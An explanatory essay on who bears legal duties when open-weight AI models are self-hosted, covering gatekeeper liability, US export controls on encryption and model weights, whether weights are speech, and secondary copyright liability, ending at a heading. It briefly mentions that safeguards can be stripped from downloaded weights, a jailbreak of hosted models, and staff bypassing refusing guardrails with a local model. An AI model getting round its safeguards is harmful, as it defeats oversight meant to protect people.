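# Who bears the legal duties when AI software runs without a hosting operator

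## What does the law lose when there is no hosting operator?

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights through training, an expensive process that adjusts them little by little until the model produces useful text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines them as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

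Most people who use AI software never have a copy of it. They type a question into a website or an app, and a company's servers compute the answer and send it back. The company is a hosting operator, which means it runs an AI system on its own servers and lets others use it over a network. Much of the law on AI and online services assumes that such a company exists, that it can see how people use the system and that a court can order it to stop.

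Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone can then download the model from a repository, a site that stores models but need not run them. The best known is Hugging Face. To use an open-weight model at home, a person also needs a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. The program loads the weights into the computer's memory, converts the user's text into numbers, and uses the weights to compute a reply one word fragment at a time. Home computers have less memory than servers, so people often choose a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. After the download, the model can run without an internet connection.

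Self-hosting means running a model on hardware that the user controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) observes that tools like Ollama let people run a model without the cloud, and so without the monitoring that a cloud company could do. The maker cannot recall the weights after publishing them, and anyone who has them can remove the maker's safeguards.

### What a hosting operator supplies

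A hosting operator does several jobs for courts and regulators, mostly as a by-product of running its business.

- **Someone to name in an order.** A judge who wants a service to stop can address one company. With self-hosting there may be thousands of copies and no list of who has them.
- **Knowledge of use.** Every request passes through the operator's servers. The publisher of a downloadable model sees a download count.
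- **Records.** An operator's logs can show an investigator what a user asked for and what came back. At home, the user decides whether to keep a log and can delete it.
- **The power to intervene.** An operator can close an account, or repair a fault for all its users at once. A publisher can issue a corrected version, but the old copies go on working.
- **Money.** An injured person has a better chance of collecting damages from a company with revenue and insurance than from a hobbyist.

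Makers of older tools never had most of these powers. The Cato Institute (2021), a Washington think tank, pointed out that nobody blames a hammer-maker for an assault, but that makers of digital tools seem to have some ability to stop bad actors from continuing. Someone who publishes a model's weights has roughly as little control over misuse as the hammer-maker.

An open-weight model can still have a hosting operator. Many companies run such models on their own servers and sell access. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter passes requests on to hosted models, so everyone who used those models through it was dealing with a hosting operator.

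A local agent can have a host for the text its model generates but not for the actions that follow. An agent is a program that uses a model to work towards a goal by calling tools and taking actions. It may run on the user's own computer and send its requests to a model on somebody else's server. The host sees the text that the agent sends, can keep it, and can close the account, but it does not control what the agent may do on the user's machine. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, gives the example of a coding agent whose model can generate a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions of the agent, the computer and the database. If the user switches the agent to a model on their own disk, there is no host for the text generation either.

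### The example release

One invented case serves as the example throughout. A lab trains a model and publishes the weights. A volunteer, who is a downstream modifier, trains it further on medical text and publishes the result under a pseudonym. A repository distributes both versions. A clinic downloads the volunteer's version and runs it on a server in its own building to summarise patients' letters. A private person downloads the same file and runs it at home for purposes nobody else knows.

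Suppose a summary leaves out a drug allergy and a patient comes to harm, and the person at home uses the model to write threats to a neighbour. The lab doesn't host the model, so it knows nothing about either event. If it hosted the model, the patient's lawyer and the police would both start with the lab, which would have logs and an account to close.

### Kraakman's test for gatekeepers

Legal scholars have a theory of when the law should make a third party, such as a hosting operator, help enforce it. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when people should be liable for a wrong they did not commit but might have prevented. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for cases where a private party can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to sign false accounts.

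The law uses gatekeepers, such as banks and auditors, mainly to reduce the cost of enforcement. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, explains that the state cannot deter everyone by raising fines, because many offenders could never pay them, and that catching more offenders is expensive. A gatekeeper is already close to the conduct and can spot it earlier and more cheaply. Cost also limits when gatekeeper liability is justified. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) says that such liability serves to "supplement" other deterrents and is justified only where the combination deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives.

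Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried over to disputes about the internet:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Private parties have too little incentive of their own to act as gatekeepers.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
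4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

He also counted the costs to innocent third parties.

Ordinary penalties work on the clinic because it has an address, patients, a reputation and probably insurance, so there is little need to recruit anyone to watch it. The private person at home may own almost nothing and leave no trace, which is the situation that originally made gatekeepers attractive.

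The incentive condition is harder to apply. A hosting operator has a commercial reason to police its service, because scandals drive customers away. The lab in the example worries about its reputation on the day of release, but it earns nothing from use at home and learns nothing about it. On Kraakman's wording, a weak private incentive is a reason for the law to step in. Huang restates the conditions as efficacy, cost and incentive, and reads the incentive condition in almost the opposite way: a suitable gatekeeper must already have an incentive, because that saves the state the expense of disciplining it. The lab therefore meets this condition on Kraakman's reading but not on Huang's. The disagreement hardly matters here, because the lab could not stop the person at home even if it wanted to.

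That inability is a failure of reliability, and it does the most damage. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct, from bouncers, who turn bad customers away, and from chaperones, who supervise a client over a long relationship. A hosting operator can act in all of these roles. The lab can act in none of them once the file has gone, because the user needs nothing more from it and it has no cooperation left to withhold. Its one chance came before publication. (The repository can still refuse a download, and device makers may have some power of their own, which makes both of them candidates to replace the host.)

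Self-hosting also weakens the gatekeepers that remain. Kraakman's reliability condition mentions market alternatives, and a downloadable model is one for a user whom a hosting operator has banned. Its quality as an alternative depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights stay private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the benchmark scores of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

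Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the larger figure may be fairer. The strongest open-weight models are also far too big for most home computers. According to Mozilla, the best model for a single server scores ten points below the top model on a widely used index, and the best for a single graphics card scores twenty-three points below. A banned user therefore loses some capability, but probably not enough for a ban to prevent most kinds of misuse.

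The remaining condition is detection, which a hosting operator can meet by searching data already on its servers. To detect misuse at home, someone would have to look inside private computers. Zittrain foresaw this pressure twenty years ago, when file-sharing programs were ceasing to rely on central websites that courts could shut down. He expected regulators to ask software makers to write programs that they could recall or alter after a user had obtained them, and perhaps even programs that disabled other people's software. A file of weights has no such connection to its maker, and adding one to every computer would burden everyone who has done nothing wrong.

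Gatekeeping harms innocent people in hosted systems too. Huang describes banks that left Caribbean countries rather than risk liability for money laundering. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) describes an example from AI. After an intrusion at Hugging Face, staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the work. Staff finished it with a quantized open model on the company's own machines.

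### How many people run open-weight models

Without a host there are no usage statistics, so the evidence on self-hosting is indirect. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the number of models had passed 3 million by 1 December 2026 and that developers had built more than 170,000 of them on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

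Download counts are a poor measure of how many people run AI models locally. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of one small model that compares texts, which plainly isn't a count of people. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, so most downloads have little to do with chatbots at home. *Economies of Open Intelligence (2025)* used internal data with duplicates removed because the public counts are less precise. The number of repositories in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own machine, is a better sign of local use. It grew by 464% over seven months of 2026, but it measures what people publish and is only weak evidence of how many run it.

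Mozilla's survey of developers offers limited evidence. It found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, though open models reached production, meaning use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Asked about obstacles, 27% named computing costs, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance and updates. A hosting operator does much of that work for its customers, but the clinic in the example has to do it alone.

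### Responsibility and control

If no single party can replace the hosting operator, an obvious answer is to divide its duties. Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal and a supporter of open-weight models, argues that responsibility should follow control. The lab controls training, testing and the decision to release. The repository controls what it displays about a model's origin and which files it checks. Whoever builds a model into a product controls which data and tools the model can reach, what needs human approval and what is logged. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road traffic, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test and a bar can lose its licence.

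The principle is attractive because it never requires people to do what they cannot do. But, as Buytaert concedes, responsibility is harder to assign when open weights split control among so many parties. In the allergy example, perhaps the lab's original model would have caught the patient's allergy, but the volunteer's extra training removed that ability without the volunteer noticing. The repository showed the volunteer's description as written, and the clinic believed it. Each party controlled only part of the process. Under the principle, the case for responsibility is strongest against the clinic, which came last and could have tested the model on its own letters, but the clinic may well understand the model least.

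Timing is also a problem, because the lab had complete control until publication and none afterward. Buytaert accepts that release could be the last moment of meaningful control over a model that made catastrophic harm much easier, and he would let a government block publication if it had clear evidence that blocking it would reduce the danger. Otherwise, his principle leaves much of the responsibility with the person at home, who has the most control over the running model and is the hardest for the authorities to see. Gomes notes a related weakness in liability rules, which give commercial actors an incentive but do not address non-commercial misuse.

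### Four questions about any duty

Control helps to decide who ought to carry a duty. Whether the duty achieves anything also depends on four separate questions: whether anyone is under the duty, whether they can perform it, whether anyone can detect a breach, and whether a sanction can reach the person responsible.

A rule could require everyone in the example to stop supplying or using the volunteer's version once its fault with allergies is public. That rule would settle who has the duty, but the other answers would vary a great deal.

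| Party | Can they perform it? | Can anyone detect a breach? | Can a sanction reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Only by warning people; it does not control the volunteer's file | Yes, a missing warning is visible | Yes, if it has assets within the court's reach |
| Volunteer | Yes for their own page, no for copies already out | Yes, the page is public | Doubtful while the pseudonym holds |
| Repository | Yes, by removing the file | Yes | Usually, since it is a company |
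| Clinic | Yes, by replacing its copy | Perhaps, through an inspection or after an injury | Yes |
| Private person | Yes, by deleting the file | Hardly ever | Yes, once someone has identified them |

The person at home could comply in seconds, and a court could fine them as easily as anyone else. The law lacks only a way to detect the breach, and a heavier fine does little to make up for that. In the standard economic account that Huang sets out, deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A fine of 10,000 euros with a one-in-10,000 chance of detection therefore deters no more than a certain fine of one euro. Raising that to 100 euros through the fine alone would require a fine of a million euros, which almost no private person could pay. With the volunteer, everyone can see the breach but nobody knows whom to fine. The same problem arises when an agent acts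 online and nobody can tell who operates it.

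## Can a government control software once it has been published?

In the 1990s the United States tried to control strong encryption software much as it controlled weapons. This software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence, and putting it on the internet counted as sending it abroad. The dispute over that policy shaped the export rules that now apply to published model weights. Lawyers still cite its court cases when they argue about whether a government may stop a lab from publishing a model.

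### Encryption as a munition

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president control exports of military goods by putting them on the United States Munitions List. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the list included software that could keep information secret. A mathematician who emailed an encryption program to a colleague in Paris therefore counted as exporting arms under the Act.

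In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon spread abroad, and in 1993 federal investigators began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. The government allowed Americans to export encryption code in printed books but not on disks, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, which readers abroad could scan and turn back into a program. Prosecutors closed the case in early 1996 without charging anyone. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and a conviction would not have removed their copies.

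Later that year President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department runs through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the licence requirement stayed. According to BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, the president controlled encryption software because it could encrypt information, and he did not mean to restrict any ideas it might convey. The courts then had to decide whether the government could control the software's capacity to encrypt separately from the ideas it conveyed.

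### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) reports that the State Department refused him permission to publish either. Bernstein sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He argued that requiring a licence to publish was a prior restraint, meaning that it stopped speech in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. A district judge agreed with him, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* still describes her 1997 ruling as the leading case on encryption and free speech.

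On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the result by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher found that the licensing scheme burdened scientific expression before publication, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, she said a lawful scheme could delay publication only for a short, fixed period and would have to allow a quick appeal in which the government had to prove that suppression was necessary.

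Fletcher's reasoning covered source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it. She wrote that cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. She expressed no view on object code, the version that a computer runs, which few people can read. That omission matters for weights, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them as they would read a program.

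Less than five months after her opinion, on 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place. Her opinion therefore has no legal force, although it is the best-known authority for the idea that code is speech and other judges have often cited it.

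*Junger v. Daley* has legal force at least in the four states that the Sixth Circuit covers. Peter Junger, who taught computer law in Ohio, wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website. He also worried that the export rules might prevent him from accepting foreign students in his course, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The district court ruled that encryption source code was not expressive enough to deserve First Amendment protection, as Chief Judge Martin recounted in the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Martin and his colleagues reversed that ruling in April 2000 because programmers use source code to exchange ideas about programming, but they did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. They sent the case back because the government had just amended the rules and Junger might no longer be able to challenge them.

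In January 2000, the Commerce Department relaxed its export rules on encryption, making special provision for what it called the "open source" approach to software (Federal Register, 2000). Programmers could now publish encryption source code without waiting for a licence, as long as they notified the government by sending it the web address or a copy by the time of export. They still could not knowingly send the code to a few embargoed countries.

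The courts do not fully explain this, because no appeals court had struck down the rules in a decision that stood. American companies had also complained for years that foreign rivals were selling encryption that they could not export themselves. In 2011 BIS gave up control of published mass-market encryption programs in object code as well. In an explanation quoted in Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), BIS came close to admitting that it could not control such software. It said that anyone can download the software once it is public, so removing it from the regulations would have no effect on export policy.

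### How the US export rules treat published software

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software and technology now fall outside the export regulations once someone has made them available to the public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". Posting them on a public website is enough. The exclusion covers model weights whether they count as software or technology.

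Because of the condition about further dissemination, a lab that posts model weights might not have published them in this sense if its licence forbids users to pass them on.

Published encryption source code is also excluded from the regulations, but its publisher must still give notice if it uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The publisher must email the code's web address to BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, or send each of them a copy. A publisher who has posted the code online must notify them again if the address changes, but not after every update. Until 2021 the duty covered standard methods too. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* gives programmers a simple test: the code must be public, and it must either use standard cryptography or have already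 been reported by email.

A company cannot use this exclusion for a whole product just because it contains open-source encryption. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* explains that such a product is a new item, which the company must assess as a whole.

Commerce has also made an exception for files that are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled cutting machine to produce a firearm or its frame. These files remain under control even after someone has posted them. So publishing software does not automatically free it from control. Commerce can write an exception for a type of file it considers dangerous, and in principle it could write one for weights.

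### Where the duty attaches and what survives publication

The encryption rules apply the duty to the act of publishing. Under BIS's definition of an encryption export, people export software when they make it available on a website that users abroad can reach, unless they take adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. Someone who later runs a downloaded copy takes no part in that export.

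In the example release, the lab's weights stop being subject to the export regulations when the lab posts them, and so does the volunteer's version when the volunteer posts it. The repository offers files that are already public. The clinic and the private person export nothing by downloading a model and running it at work or at home. If the clinic trains the model further and sends the unpublished result to a partner hospital abroad, it cannot rely on the exclusion for published software. It probably needs no licence for most destinations, but it would have to check.

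Rules about dealing with particular people also still apply after software is published. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers economic sanctions, which bar many transactions with listed people and countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the statute behind most US sanctions has an exemption for "informational materials" that resembles the exclusion for published software. The exemption concerns material that already exists, so weights on a public website might qualify. Further training by an American company for a sanctioned customer would be much harder to exempt, because the customer would be paying for something new.

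One end-use rule in the US export regulations, § 744.6, forbids Americans to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services without a licence. This can include help with items that the regulations do not otherwise cover, so an engineer who knowingly installed a published model for such a programme could break the rule. The lab that published the model would usually not know about the installation, whereas a hosting operator could try to identify its customer.

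### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export, anywhere in the world, the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total is a rough measure of the computing used to train a model. The rule did not apply to closed models below the threshold or to open-weight models of any size, according to *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, by the law firm King & Spalding.

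The government's list of controlled items had a separate entry for model weights, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Gomes criticised the exclusion of published weights because it left most open-source AI development outside the controls. A lab that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign company could avoid the requirement by publishing them. Few labs would give away a very expensive model just to avoid a licence application, so the gap was probably less serious in practice than it sounds. But the rule did not restrict labs that wanted to publish for other reasons.

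No company ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document deals mainly with licences for chips and overseas data centres, and states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms the effective date.

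BIS said the rescission covered the worldwide licence requirement and the "other regulatory changes" of the 2025 rule. Those changes included ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights, so BIS appears to have rescinded it too, although it did not mention the entry by number in that description. Nothing changes for open-weight models, because the entry never covered them.

### The June 2026 directive

Between the announcement and the formal rescission, the Trump administration applied export law to AI models in another way. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic hosts both models and keeps their weights private. Techdirt's *Export controls stories* reported that the government acted in response to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards,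 which it had learned about from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic.

Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The models were back on 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the export controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

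Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security can send to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter was poorly suited to this restriction. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a few countries but applied the licence requirement to all foreign nationals.

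It is also doubtful whether someone who uses a hosted model receives an export. Commerce relied partly on the idea of a "deemed export", under which an American who releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States may count as having sent it to the foreigner's home country. But people who use Fable send questions and get answers without ever seeing the weights, and BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

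Commerce could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on a huge number of the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source code. Distillation is similarly laborious. The company Legion Legaltech made related arguments in a lawsuit against the directive on 23 June.

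Although its legal theory was weak, Commerce got Anthropic to switch off both models on the day of the letter. Anthropic controlled the servers, was subject to US law and had a lot to lose by refusing.

With published weights, the government has a stronger argument that something has crossed a border, because a person abroad receives the model. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. But the regulations exclude published software, so they do not cover these weights, and the lab cannot switch the model off. For this reason, an article in Just Security argued that export controls on open models would be porous, and that governments should assess the risk of each model and choose a suitable form of release.

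A letter that reached the lab before publication might have more effect, because the weights would still be private and therefore subject to the regulations. The lab could still object that § 734.7 requires only that the public can get the software without restriction and does not mention permission. Commerce would have a stronger case if it first amended the section, as it did for gun files.

The government seems to have taken the opposite approach. Its new framework encourages companies to submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. The framework is voluntary and unpublished, and it reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, August 2026). In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

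If the reports are right, the government reviews hosted models, which it could later get switched off, but exempts open-weight models, which it could not. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from risk review. That seems right. Review before publication matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the lab cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

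### Are weights speech?

An American government that wanted to stop a lab from publishing weights would also have to deal with the First Amendment. The argument against such a control has three steps:

1. Source code is expressive, so the First Amendment protects people who publish it.
2. Weights are like source code in the respects that matter.
3. The government therefore needs a strong justification to restrict the publication of weights, especially if it requires a licence in advance.

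Each step is open to challenge, and the courts have recently made the first one harder to rely on.

#### Expression and function in code

*Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 Second Circuit case, concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Corley had posted the program's source and object code online, and a federal statute banned distributing such tools.

The court held that code is protected speech when it communicates with another programmer, even if it is object code, because an expert can learn something from it. Communication with an ordinary user may also be protected, depending on what the program conveys, but a programmer's instructions to a computer never are. Corley still lost, because the statute applied to his program's ability to make a computer unlock a DVD, which the court did not regard as speech. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires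 the government to have an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and to restrict no more speech than necessary.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit went further in a case about 3D-printed guns. The full opinion is attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol without a serial number. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. The company argued that all computer code is protected expression.

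The judges disagreed. They held that code can qualify for First Amendment protection, but whoever claims it must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Purely functional code does not qualify. A court should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what, if anything, it communicates.

The judges borrowed a joke from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to explain why usefulness for teaching is not enough: robbing a bank is an instructive way to show someone how to rob a bank. They also rejected the Sixth Circuit's analogy in *Junger* between source code and a musical score. Unlike a score, code can carry out a task merely because someone has written it.

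Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or what they expressed. The trial court had offered the company a chance to add those details, but it declined. The ruling leaves open whether a better complaint about the same files would succeed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection, provided that judges find their code expressive. The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the justices have not yet decided whether they will. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

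#### Whether weights resemble source code

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, rejects the second step. He compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little of the Python programming language can follow the source code, but even an expert can't understand the weights by reading them. People generally use weights to make a computer run a model, not to communicate with each other.

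Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which they compare to object code.

Weights may still be speech, because researchers study them to find out how models work, and the volunteer in the example publishes them partly so that others can build on them. Even Rozenshtein accepts that specialists can learn about a model through sophisticated computational analysis. Under *Corley*, a file may be speech if one expert can learn something from another through it, even if it looks like gibberish to everyone else. The Third Circuit's test is harder to meet because it depends on actual or intended use. Under that test, a researcher who publishes a small model to demonstrate a finding would have a good case, while a lab that publishes a model for millions of people to run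 would have a much weaker one.

Rozenshtein accepts some exceptions. Someone who distributes weights to protest AI regulation would be expressing a message. Users may also have rights of their own, because a ban on weights might stop them from using a model to express themselves. He compares this to a video game, which the government could not ban from sale even though the game's object code is not itself protected. But he argues that most people use models in the cloud and do not need the weights.

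That answer depends on hosted models remaining available, and in June 2026 the government had two of the best switched off for more than two weeks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, defends the slogan that code is speech and applies it to those controls. It argues that freedom of expression requires access to software tools, and that export controls on AI models raise the same concerns as the old controls on encryption. This argument concerns what people can do with a model, so it does not depend on whether anyone can read the weights. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited regulation, if the rules are rational and even-handed.

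#### What the government would have to justify

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, takes a position between Rozenshtein and EFF. He thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Going by Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein*, these could include a short deadline for officials, a quick appeal to a court and a burden of proof on the government. A legislature would lose little by including them. If a court later decided that weights are speech, the system would have a better chance of surviving, and if not, labs would still have some defence against arbitrary decisions. Mark and Scher also expect that a licensing system with adequate procedures could survive, but think Congress would have to pass a new law to authorise it.

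Whether weights count as speech may therefore matter less than how the government restricts them. Corley's code counted as speech, but he still lost because the statute targeted what the code could do. A narrow rule against publishing models with a specific dangerous capability might survive for the same reason. A secret letter requiring one company to get a licence, without clear criteria, would closely resemble the scheme that Fletcher condemned.

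The government would also have to explain what a restriction could achieve. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is ahead of the best American one, so a US ban on publishing models at the level of today's best open ones would leave the stronger Chinese weights online. A ban would make more sense for a model well ahead of anything already public, if the government acted before the lab published it. After publication, the government could only act against people other than the lab, for instance by punishing those who download the weights, as some have proposed for Chinese models.

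## Is the maker of a tool liable for what its users do with it?

In 1976 two film studios sued Sony because people were using its video recorders to copy television programmes. The lawsuit began a line of copyright decisions that later covered file-sharing programs and internet access, and lawyers now apply those decisions to AI models.

Someone who copies a protected work without permission infringes copyright directly. Secondary liability is liability for someone else's wrong. The Copyright Act has no general rule on secondary liability, so judges developed two doctrines, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) sets out. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it doesn't know about the particular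 copying. Courts have applied this rule to the owners of entertainment venues where musicians played songs without permission. Contributory liability applies to those who encourage or help an infringer. Until March 2026, lower courts generally asked whether the defendant knew about the infringement and had induced it, caused it or "materially contributed" to it.

### Sony and the video recorder

Universal and Disney sought money from Sony and an order against further sales of its Betamax recorder. They sought no relief against viewers, including the one Betamax owner they named as a defendant, who was a client of their own law firm, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

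Sony won by five votes to four. The majority borrowed a rule from patent law, under which a company may sell an ordinary article of commerce that some buyers will use to infringe, as long as the article is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax easily met this test, because most owners used it to record a programme and watch it once later. The majority considered this fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. Many copyright owners, including the big sports leagues, also did not object to it.

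The judges also worried about giving Universal and Disney control over the sale of video recorders. The two companies together owned well under 10% of what American television showed, and if they could stop sales, they would be deciding for everyone who owned or watched the rest. A lab could make the same argument against an author who wanted to block the release of a general-purpose model.

Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, much as the lab in the example release has none after a download. But a new Betamax contained no television programmes, and the majority contrasted Sony with a film company that had supplied the copied work itself. That company had made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur*, advertised it for public showing, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1911. A model's maker looks more like the film company if the model can reproduce pages from its training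 data, although that also raises the separate question of whether the weights are themselves an infringing copy.

### Napster, Aimster and Grokster

Napster, which launched in 1999, kept an index of songs on its own servers. When someone logged on, the program sent Napster a list of the songs on that person's computer. Other users searched the index and downloaded songs directly from that computer. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster was probably liable under both doctrines, because it knew about specific infringing files and could have removed them from the index or blocked the users who offered them. The court accepted that the software had lawful uses. It also limited Napster's duty to what its system could see, which was file names and not file contents. Napster could not build a filter good enough for the trial judge, and it closed the service that July.

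Aimster let people exchange files through instant-messaging services and encrypted the transfers so that its operator could not tell what anyone was copying. In 2003 Judge Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, treated this deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. The court also counted against Aimster that its tutorial used copyrighted songs as examples and that it had no evidence of anyone using the service lawfully.

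A lab that publishes weights cannot see its users either, but for the ordinary reason that people want to run the model on their own machines. Posner's reasoning would fit better if internal emails showed that a company had stopped hosting a model to avoid learning what its customers were copying.

Grokster and StreamCast, the next defendants, had no index to search. Their programs let users' computers find one another and exchange files without a central server. The lower courts ruled in their favour because the companies could not tell who was copying what. But the companies knew that infringement was widespread. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. Users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software.

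In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the judgment for the two companies. Justice Souter's opinion, available from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, holds that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". Clear statements or other active steps must show that purpose, and some users must actually have infringed.

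Souter found plenty of evidence of the companies' purpose. Napster was then facing closure, and both companies tried to attract its users. In a draft advertisement, StreamCast asked where those users had gone "when the lights went off at Napster", and Grokster sent out a newsletter promoting its software's ability to find popular copyrighted songs. Neither company tried to filter out infringing files. Both made money from advertisements, so their revenue rose as people copied more.

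Souter said the advertising income alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent, and he made the same point in a footnote about the lack of a filter. Customer support and software updates are not enough either. A lab therefore doesn't become liable for copyright infringement just because it publishes a model without safeguards against copying. If it also told people they could use the model to get an author's books for free, the missing safeguards would be further evidence of unlawful intent.

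Grokster agreed to stop distributing its program in November 2005. By then people had the software on their own computers, and it could find files without a Grokster server.

### Cox v. Sony Music

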